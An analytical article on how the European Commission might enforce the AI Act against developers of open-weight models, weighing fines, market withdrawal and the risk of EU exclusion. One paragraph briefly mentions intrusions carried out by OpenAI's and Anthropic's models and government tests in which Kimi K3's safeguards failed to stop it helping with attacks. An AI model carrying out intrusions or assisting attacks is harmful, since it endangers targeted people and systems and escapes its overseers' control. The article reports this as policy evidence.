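The EU's general regulation on market surveillance allows authorities to order the removal of online content, or restrict access to a website, as a last resort against a serious risk from an AI system. This could apply to a chatbot that runs on the weights, but it is doubtful whether it could apply to a page that offers only the weights, because they are a model rather than a system. The Commission can sometimes act under other laws too. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under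 the microscope* recounts that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with Grok. In that case, too, the Commission was acting against a large online service.

A restriction would therefore mostly affect businesses that want to stay within the law, and would not affect people who already have a copy for criminal purposes. European cloud companies might stop offering the model, and banks might stop buying products built on it, even without an order addressed to them.

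The threat of a fine is also weaker for a provider with few European customers. Suppose a foreign developer earns 2 million euros a year from hosted access in the EU and faces a fine of 15 million. The fine exceeds seven years of its European income, so it may prefer to close the service, leave the weights on a hub abroad and refuse to pay. The Commission would then lose most of its influence over the developer, but Europeans could still download the model.

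### The case for firm enforcement

Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She argued that the AI Office should concentrate its small staff on the few developers of the most capable models, and should examine biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a major incident. The later open letter calls for the Commission to go beyond information requests where necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

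Virkkunen gave a related reason when she told TVN24 that competition is so intense that companies may release products without testing them enough. If regulators never penalise this, a careful developer loses time to its competitors and gains nothing in return.

Both arguments are stronger for open weights, because the Commission can do little after the weights are uploaded and the prospect of a fine has to influence the developer before then. A fine imposed two years later can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, but it may persuade the next developer to finish its tests.

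The evidence from 2026 is less specific. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models support closer supervision of advanced AI in general, but neither company had published those models' weights. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 are more relevant. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, which shows that a capable open-weight model can have weak safeguards, but not that its developer broke the Act.

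### The case that it would drive open releases out of the EU

The licences for Meta's multimodal Llama 4 models and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B already exclude some or all users in the EU. Opponents of strict enforcement can argue that more developers might add such exclusions once the Commission can impose fines, since these two did so before it could.

Weaker enforcement of Article 55 might not have changed Meta's or Tencent's decision to exclude the EU. When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, it told Axios that the problem was training on European users' data under data protection law, not the AI Act. Tencent also excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea, where the AI Act doesn't apply. Still, the licences show that developers will leave out the EU when they consider its rules too uncertain.

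There is some evidence in the other direction. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a permissive licence on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties for general-purpose models began, and didn't exclude the EU. That model is probably below the compute threshold, so it is weak evidence of how developers of larger models will behave. The Commission's powers are also too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on releases.

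American politics could add to the pressure. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an 890-million-euro fine for Google under a different law, according to Soares. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further, according to Bloomberg. An American developer could see this as a reason to avoid Europe, or to expect help from the US government if it stays.

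The most persuasive argument against strict enforcement is that it could reduce lawful use in Europe far more than dangerous use. If a developer excludes the EU from a model's licence, people can still get the files from a mirror, and attackers will ignore the licence. The firm in Lyon would have to find another model or risk becoming the provider of this one. Strict enforcement could also make European companies more dependent on a few hosted services, although Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones.

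The seriousness of this danger depends on what the Commission enforces. Testing a model before release, answering questions and reading incident reports cost little compared with training it, so few developers would give up the EU market over them. Fining developers for not retrieving released copies, which nobody can do, would give them a much stronger reason to leave. So far the Commission has asked questions and has not demanded anything that a publisher of open weights couldn't do.

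The 2 August 2027 deadline for older models should provide better evidence, because it will show whether Meta carries out the Article 55 duties for Llama 3 405B, contests them or deletes its download pages. If Meta deleted the pages, the Commission would have to decide whether to pursue a company that had left copies of its model running across Europe.
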